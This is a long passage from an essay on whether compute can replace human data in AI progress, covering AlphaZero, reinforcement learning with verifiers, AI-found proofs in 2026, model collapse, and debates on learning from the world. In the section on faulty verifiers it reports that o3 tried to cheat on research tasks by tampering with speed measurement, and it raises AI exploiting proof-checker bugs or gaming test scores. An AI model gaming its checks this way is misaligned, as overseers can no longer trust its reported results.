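- **Cheap simulation.** If each game took an hour on a physical machine, 44 million of them would take 5,000 years.
- **A certain verdict.** If the scoring sometimes gave the win to the wrong player, the network would learn to play for those mistakes.

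Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero as an example of computation creating structure that a limited learner can use, but the example is narrow because it depends on these conditions.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

Search also makes a trained network stronger, but it uses inference compute every time the network plays. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its better-trained evaluation of positions made up for nearly 900 times less search.

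In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this exchange in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. With ten times the training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until there was no search left to cut. Jones was surprised that the exchange between training and search was so even, since search seems to take much less compute than training. This is probably because search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play in all positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

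Even with unlimited correct data, learning some games would take an impractical amount of compute. The compute needed for perfect play in Hex rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. A 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 19×19 board would take the same card nearly 100,000 years.

A language model can use extra inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning or attempting a problem many times. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares a small model that did this with a model 14 times its size, using equal total compute. The small model did better on problems it could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of compute. On some tasks, including simple counting questions with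 irrelevant details added, models did worse the longer they reasoned (Gema and colleagues, 2025, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*).

Making many attempts helps little unless something can pick out the right one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model try to fix real software faults that came with tests. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. They also gave Llama 3 8B a set of mathematics problems without a verifier. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 83% to 98%. Over the same range, the score when a majority vote or a scoring model picked the answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

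### Proof checkers and tests as verifiers

Reinforcement learning turns the attempts that a verifier accepts into training data. One widely used method has the model try each problem several times and gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems must therefore be hard enough that the model sometimes fails and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

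The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without first giving the model any worked solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning also grew much longer during training, although nobody had given it examples of long reasoning to copy.

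DeepMind's AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but took up to three days on a problem. While it searched for an answer, it also generated variations of the problem and trained on them.

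For programming, the verifier is usually a set of tests. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so companies can generate many problems and keep the solutions that pass. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

More compute for this kind of training eventually stops helping. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how success rates rise. They fitted the curve

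R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The success rate approaches a ceiling, A, however much compute is added. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only made the model approach it sooner. This resembles what Kim and colleagues found for scarce text: a better learning algorithm made additional processors worth using.

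### Systems that set their own problems

AlphaZero never ran out of suitable problems, because its opponent improved as fast as it did. A language model can outgrow a fixed list of exercises, so researchers have tried letting models write their own.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model set and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The setter earns

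1 − s

where s is the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, except that puzzles which every attempt or no attempt solves earn nothing. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. The researchers started the process with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though every puzzle was about code. Larger models gained more, with overall scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle describes only this last phase of training, since the 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on more than 5 trillion tokens of code and text.

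Later systems changed where the problems and verdicts come from:

- *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has one copy of a model write mathematics problems and another solve them. It has no verifier and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these "correct" answers that really were correct fell from 79% to 63%.
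- *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the setter base its questions on documents that the solver can't see. This gave gains of about 9 points in both mathematics and general reasoning.
- *Self-play SWE-RL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) has a model plant faults in real software and then repair them. Its score on a standard test of fixing software rose by 10.4 points.

SPICE and Self-play SWE-RL both rely on material that people wrote. In experiments so far, models that set their own problems have improved for a while, but researchers have tended to improve them further by bringing outside material back in.

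### How AI systems found the proofs of 2026

Mathematics has exact rules, and proofs can be checked easily and with certainty. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that people had sought for decades. In one case, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specially for mathematics.

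In September, another OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof, explained in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. OpenAI executives said the work used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

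According to details quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, during which they sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, and the total is more than 40% of the amount of text that GPT-3 trained on. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

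This search used some outside information. OpenAI began it after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had spent almost a year on related questions, partly using OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that no person or AI on its side saw their work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of the products had helped to improve its models. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested where spending a few million dollars on compute might produce a result.

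OpenAI's next release needed far less compute for each result. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that in October the company published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its service for difficult questions.

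*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that this meant 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The model solved 63% of the 372 problems fully and special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Most of the results were general proofs, and about a fifth were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find by trying many cases. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for ten results, but its account of the release doesn't explain how it trained the model.

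One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. Their location determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they could have been. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and infer that the result took much more compute than the others.

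In November, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, in a very different way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one where two ideas seemed likely to combine, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

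Together, these results are strong evidence that computation can produce knowledge nobody had before, as long as something can check it, but weaker evidence that only processors matter. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. AlphaZero did not need human games, but Claude built on human mathematics and had an expert to suggest directions.

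### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so its skill must have come from its training. A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, so this training might add new abilities or only make the model use its existing ones more reliably.

Researchers test this by giving the model before reinforcement learning, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

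pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 5%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 7.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model solves only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. In one test on programming problems, training raised the score from 23.8% to 28.1% with one attempt, but with 128 attempts the base model solved about 50% and the trained model 42.8%. The researchers also read some of the base model's reasoning on hard mathematics problems and found valid solutions, so the model was not just guessing the final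 numbers.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that a Qwen model trained with random rewards improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from habits the model already had, such as working through a problem by writing code. Random rewards did little for models from other families, which suggests that results from Qwen models alone are weaker evidence than they seem.

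In other experiments, models gained new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 136,000 varied problems for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. On some kinds of logic puzzle, the base model failed almost every time even with 128 attempts, while the trained model solved nearly all of these puzzles. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up functions and then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model got better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems did not have this effect.

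The findings can be reconciled by looking at how the models were trained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They found that reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for them and earlier training had included at least a little of the relevant material. Many of the studies that found no new abilities used short training runs on problems that the base model could often solve.

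Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the model needs. A language model gives every possible proof some probability, however small. If a base model would find a certain proof once in 10^30 attempts, it has the ability only in the sense that a random typist does. Reinforcement learning that raises the chance to one in a thousand has replaced an impossible amount of inference compute with a feasible amount of training compute, much as training replaced search in Hex. The dispute is then mostly about how much inference compute training can replace. Reinforcement learning can't begin to do this until the model succeeds at least occasionally, and language models have so far relied on what they learned from people to reach that point.

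### Rewriting text and learning from a model's own output

Most writing has no verifier, but processors can still produce more training data from it, for example by having a model reword existing pages. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing reworded pages with the originals made training about three times faster. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tested the method on factual knowledge for its model Kimi K2 (2025). A model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8% on a set of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings scored 28.9%. The facts were the same, so the gain came from the varied wording.

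Another method is distillation, which Kim and colleagues used to turn an ensemble into one model. DeepSeek compared it with reinforcement learning on a model of 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on solutions written by the much larger R1. Transformer points out that a smaller company can multiply its effective compute severalfold in this way. The gain comes from training already done on another company's processors, so distillation can't by itself explain progress at the leading laboratories.

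If models are repeatedly trained on their own output, that output can deteriorate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. Given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

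When each model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare things disappear by chance. If a word makes up one millionth of a text and a model that has learned this frequency writes a million words, the word has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later one. Common words take the place of rare ones, and each model adds its own errors.

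Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't throw away the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they compared replacing the old data in every generation with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting straight lines, they could calculate the outcome exactly. After n generations of replacement, the error due to noise in the data is n times as large as at the start. If all the earlier data stays in the training set, the error never exceeds

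1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its starting value. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same difference. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

So collapse isn't a serious threat to a developer who keeps the human text. But the reply shows only that unchecked output does limited harm, because the error in the calculation still goes up. Output improves a model only if it is better than what the model would otherwise produce, and something has to make it better: a search, a larger model, a new way of presenting known facts, or a filter that removes mistakes.

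### When the verifier is missing or wrong

Harder problems need a more reliable verifier. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a verifier accepts every right answer along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the training data is correct. If one attempt in a million is right, the correct share drops to 0.01%. More processors don't raise that share, because they increase the number of right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

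Training can make this worse by teaching a model to look for the verifier's mistakes. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the way a program measured its speed. Software tests are particularly vulnerable because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Proof checkers are the most reliable verifiers available, but they still needed repairs in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs, including several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to, but built a checker that comes with its own formal proof, and the Lean community gathered 36 checkers in all. *Lean verification of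 the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and several independent checkers accepted it. Two separate tools also compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, which matters because a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass all the other checks.

Compute can thus substitute for human data in board games, formal mathematics and the parts of programming that good tests cover. In other areas, people have to build the verifier first, which can be slow. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes practice environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that trying to do it too quickly would "just produce slop". No program can check answers to some questions, such as whether a drug is safe over 20 years or whether a company's strategy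 will succeed, because these depend on future events, and generating more answers doesn't reveal which one is right.

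## What has to be learned from the outside world

When no program can check an answer, the evidence has to come from the world, and collecting it may take longer than any calculation. François Chollet built an argument against the intelligence explosion on this point in 2017. Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published, quotes the main steps:

1. Every intelligence we know of is specialised. A human brain expects hands that grasp and eyes in a head that turns, so a newborn's brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days.
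2. People get most of their ability from their surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have learned to read.
3. Great intelligence doesn't bring great power. If it did, the people with the highest IQs would be solving the world's major problems. The bottleneck is their environment, not their brains.
4. When one part of a system improves itself, other parts start to hold it back. Science uses its own results to make further progress, yet that progress is only linear.

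Chollet concluded that improving an AI's "brain" alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone cannot raise a factory's output.

### The replies to Chollet

Chollet supported the first step with the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes that every sequence is equally likely. Yudkowsky answered that generality comes in degrees, and used a coin of unknown bias as an example. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

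(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule starts with an estimate of one half. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate will be about 72.5% after 100 tosses. A rule that always estimates 73% does better on this coin from the first toss, but it can't adjust to any other coin. So a general rule needs some observations to get close to the right answer, though not very many.

The same reasoning applies to the octopus. Yudkowsky suggested that the brain's control of movement may resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which puts the chance of heads at 73% before the first toss. If the coin really lands heads 7% of the time, the rule will still give 13% after 1,000 tosses, whereas it would give 7.1% if it had started with no tosses counted. Wrong expectations slow learning but don't prevent it, and people do learn to fly aeroplanes. Yudkowsky's main objection to Chollet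 is therefore that an AI may need some experience of a new situation, but not necessarily a lot. Learning to use an octopus's body might take three days.

On the second step, Yudkowsky argued that evolution had no reason to store in the genes what every child reliably gets from other people. Feral children are therefore evidence that humans need culture, but little evidence about other possible minds. His argument is right about minds in general, but the AIs we have did need culture, which they got from an enormous amount of text.

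The third step is the weakest. The achievements of geniuses don't show what a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's could do, because even John von Neumann didn't have such a brain. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes anyone influential, and gave the example of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who had a rather sad life. But Barak also said that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough.

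Barak rejected the fourth step, because scientists turn their results into tools. Quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy's exponential growth, although he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear, which he blamed on bureaucracy. Economic growth is poor evidence about an AI in a data centre, since the economy also gained people, machines and new observations as it grew. Yudkowsky made a more modest guess about a closed system, that AI might progress 50 times faster if AI researchers ran 1,000 times faster in a virtual world with computers but no new physics or biology experiments.

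Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. He saw no strong reason why a more general program couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning, since civilisation also taught itself "by a certain sort of self-play". But civilisation could test its ideas against the world. A ship built on a bad theory of hulls sank. These replies refute Chollet's claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. They don't refute the claim that a mind needs something outside itself to learn from, though how much it needs is an empirical question.

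### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton think an AI has to learn a great deal from the outside world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't make an AI superhuman in most important subjects. They imagine an AI that learned to reason from the people of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained physical events by spirits, 1,000 years ago by God and 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People had to test their ideas against the world to get beyond each of these explanations.

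Human judgement of an AI's answers has a similar limit. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, training will steer the model away from any recipe the expert underrates. If people bake the cakes and report how they taste, the score can show that the expert was wrong. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of score a grounded reward. For a health assistant, they suggest combining resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, recorded over many months. The user would choose the goal and say how satisfied they were with the results, and a second neural network would learn from this how to combine the measurements into a score.

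"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that AI will come to learn mostly from its own experience. Its main evidence is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by practice. The proofs of 2026 strengthened the case, because AI systems that practised with a verifier went well beyond what mathematicians knew. But these systems had first learned from human writing, much of which records experience. A model trained on Cavendish's results, for example, doesn't have to repeat his experiment. The evidence so far therefore favours adding experience to human text over replacing it.

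Silver and Sutton are now testing stronger versions of their idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce that their firm is backing Silver's new laboratory, which plans to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, without pre-training. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argues that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

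Silver and Sutton accept that experience of the physical world takes time to collect. They point out that even a drug designed by a very good AI will still need trials in patients, and they say this may put a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

### Four kinds of missing data

People have not written down everything they can do. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Training a model on this is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude writes persuasive advice about but does not play very well. Programming is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself.

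Factories contain a lot of this unwritten, or tacit, skill. Reed told Transformer that capturing it at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, might take having every employee wear a camera, describe the job aloud and answer the AI's questions. Even then, Reed expects it would take months of recordings, and then more time to find out how to train on them, because the first attempt wouldn't work.

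Other data exists, but its owners won't share it. A bank's finished financial model may be public while the steps that produced it remain private. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, mentions reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build such models as training examples. Many companies regard their records as their main advantage over competitors, and AI sellers now attract these companies as customers by promising never to train on their data.

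Davidson expects money to solve most of this. An AI company could offer more than the owner's expected future profits, or train a separate model that only the owner may use. The second offer seems more likely to succeed, though what the model learns at one bank then wouldn't help anyone else. Either way, negotiations would cause the delay, and more processors wouldn't shorten it.

Some questions have no data yet because nobody has done the experiment. Reed doubts that any AI company could tell which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. To design a better one, an AI would need advice from soldiers at the front and would have to see its first prototypes crash. Reed thinks markets pose the same problem, since nobody knows what customers want from a new product until they choose whether to buy it. This goes a little too far, because companies' sales forecasts from past purchases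 are often roughly right. But when a forecast is wrong, more simulation based on the same purchases is unlikely to reveal the error.

Finally, some results take years to appear. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, as Transformer points out. Even ordinary drug trials are slow. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients who die within five years from p₁ = 10% to p₂ = 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs

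(1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 3,200

patients with the drug and as many without it. If the drug works from the first day, about twice as many patients could give the answer in half the time. But no number of patients can show in one year whether a drug causes harm in the fifth. A better AI could still help a lot, for instance by choosing more promising drugs or by finding a blood test that predicts later deaths, although somebody would have to check the blood test against actual deaths too.

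### Why driving took longer than chess

AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in four hours of training. In 2009, Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo. Transformer describes a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see a similar loop in both projects, in which the system acts, its developers collect the results, and training improves the next version. The loop is much slower for cars because a bad decision can kill someone.

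According to Waymo (2023), its developers could draw on tens of millions of miles on public roads over a decade and tens of billions in simulation, roughly 1,000 simulated miles for every real one. Only about one million of the real miles were without a human driver. Even with that much simulation, engineers need real roads to find out what the simulator leaves out, because it contains only what its builders have already seen or thought of. Chess programs don't have this problem because the rules are the whole game, so a simulator can reproduce it perfectly.

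Showing that the cars are safe takes even more driving. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had the same death rate, λ, the chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−λm). That falls to 5% at

m = 3/λ ≈ 250 million miles

so a fleet must drive about that far without a death before anyone can be reasonably confident that it is safer than human drivers in this respect. A thousand cars averaging 30 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost a year. More cars would shorten the wait, but more chips would not.

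Waymo has now driven that far. Its safety page lists 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, which Waymo (2026) compares with over 300 human lifetimes of driving. In September it opened its service to the public in three more cities, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Driving may overstate how long AI will take to learn other skills. Engineers had to invent sensors and methods along the way, and most of the 271 million miles were driven to carry passengers, not because the software needed the practice. Once the system worked, the total also grew from one million driverless miles to 271 million in less than three and a half years. Waymo could copy its software to every new car, whereas each teenager has to learn to drive from the beginning.

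### How little data people need

A teenager learns to drive with far less practice, though. Twenty hours at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. Waymo's developers had used "tens of millions" of road miles by early 2023, and even 20 million is over 30,000 times as many.

The difference for language looks larger still. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* cites an estimate that people have encountered about 350 million words by college age. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens each, and The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the larger one, V4-Pro. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is around 25 trillion words, or about 70,000 times as many as a person has encountered by college age.

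But V4-Pro also knows far more subjects and languages than a student does, so it makes more sense to compare a single skill. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a grammar test in which a model should give the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability than the incorrect one. A small model called Pythia went from 48% right, about what guessing would give, to 74% after training on about 230 billion words. A 13-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. However, Pythia's developers weren't trying to save data. In a research contest called BabyLM, teams have trained models on only 100 million words and scored above 80% on the same kind of test. So when researchers try to reduce the data a model needs to learn basic grammar, they can close most of the gap with people.

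Knowledge of the world is harder to acquire without outside data. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on what individual children between 6 and 36 months old heard. With more data, their grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and everyday facts improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text. This isn't surprising, since a child learns what "hot" means partly by eating hot soup, not only by hearing the word. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that such recordings catch only part of what children hear and experience. The recordings in that study total 4.67 million words, while a young child may hear tens of millions.

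The senses supply a lot of data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to 115 terabytes over the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, close to the roughly 130 terabytes of text that V4-Pro trained on. But blind people also learn language from a few hundred million words, so sight can't be the main explanation. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) points to the wider context in which people meet language. Children can also ask questions and see how others react. And evolution has given them expectations that suit the world, like a version of Laplace's rule whose starting count happens to be right.

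People also get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, at ages from 8 to 36 months. In Frank's model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word are proportional to

t^κ

If children simply accumulated experience at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. The five groups of children had κ values from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the odds rise about 2.7-fold over those two months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

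Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ values stayed close to 1, so their learning did not speed up. Some of the children's acceleration may come from growing brains, and some from better pronunciation, because the reports count words that children say, not words they understand. But some of it probably comes from children using words they know to work out new ones. Large language models can do something similar within a single prompt, often using a new word correctly after one example. Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after training on far more data than any child receives.

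A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has likewise already spent years learning other things. People therefore show much of their sample efficiency when they already know a lot. This leaves open whether an AI could use digital tasks to learn how to learn equally well, then apply that skill to an unfamiliar job.

### Can a learning algorithm transfer when a trained model doesn't?

In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that if AIs in a data centre invented an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, it would probably work on real jobs too. Learning methods have carried over to new tasks before. A network that has learned chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can also train one to play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now handles images and sound. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people have used it to do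 string theory.

Davidson suggests developing such an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. The developers would keep changing it until it learned all of them quickly, and would also check it on a few physical tasks. He sees several possible ways to build one, including better training from scratch, synthetic data and models that learn more from their prompts. He is unsure whether training from scratch alone would match human learning efficiency, because it isn't clear how much the learning efficiency of language models has improved.

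The remaining data would then be easy to collect. If 1,000 people in some occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

of experience. Davidson rounds this to 300 years and guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of becoming superhuman at AI research.

The examples show that learning algorithms can transfer to new domains, but not that they stay efficient when they do. The transformer worked on images, but it beat networks designed for them only after training on hundreds of millions of images. In the human example, evolution tuned our learning in the physical world, and we later applied it to abstract subjects, often with 20 years of schooling. Davidson's argument mostly needs transfer in the other direction, from digital tasks to physical ones. An algorithm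 that learns fast because its expectations fit digital tasks might start a physical job with strong expectations that are wrong, as if it had already counted 72 heads and 26 tails for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Testing algorithms on a wide range of tasks would reduce this risk, and Davidson is right that AI companies can do this deliberately, which evolution could not.

Reed doubts that the tests would be good enough. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard programming test. If scores can mislead this much in programming, where checking is relatively easy, they could mislead more in politics or management. AIs in an isolated data centre might spend a year improving their scores without getting better at the work the tests are meant to measure. Reed named the essay after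 this problem. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Reed compares the isolated AI to himself preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks reading strategy guides and planning every round. His plans are usually useless within five minutes of the start because the other players do things he didn't expect.

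Reed also points to how developers add abilities now. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single weakness in a leading model. If training generalised well, this piecemeal work should not be necessary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer, suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts at work) in every field.

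These are good arguments against expecting a trained model to pick up every job unaided, but they are less convincing against a better learning algorithm. Reed writes that efficiency is useless without any relevant data. But a person who starts a new job has usually seen no recording of it either, and often becomes competent within months by combining general knowledge with a little practice. Reed replies that nobody could recognise an algorithm that learns as well as a person without real problems to test it on. That is plausible, but AI companies already have some real problems in their own software, computer clusters and offices. Reed also concedes that a company could build factories and have the workers wear cameras, which is close to what Davidson proposes, so the two disagree mainly about whether this would take months or years.

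Recordings have a limitation that affects both estimates: they show what experts did, but not what would have happened if a beginner had done something else. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a learner copies experts with one mistake per 1,000 steps, and each mistake leads to situations that no expert recorded, from which the learner never recovers. With an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the expected number of steps that go wrong is about

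εT²/2

Over 100 steps, that is 5 wrong steps. A learner that had practised recovering from mistakes at once would go wrong on only εT = 0.1 steps. So an AI that had watched every surgeon in a country would still need to practise operating, either in a very good simulator or under supervision. Supervised practice takes as long as the operations do.

The 333 years are also 1,000 separate periods of four months. This is excellent for recording rare events, because something that happens to each worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times. If the workers had a job where they finished each task and saw the result within a day, they would record around 80,000 complete attempts, which may well be enough for an efficient learner. The large number of workers doesn't help with slow processes, however. If they were developing drugs that take ten years to reach patients, they would not record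 any drug's development from beginning to end.

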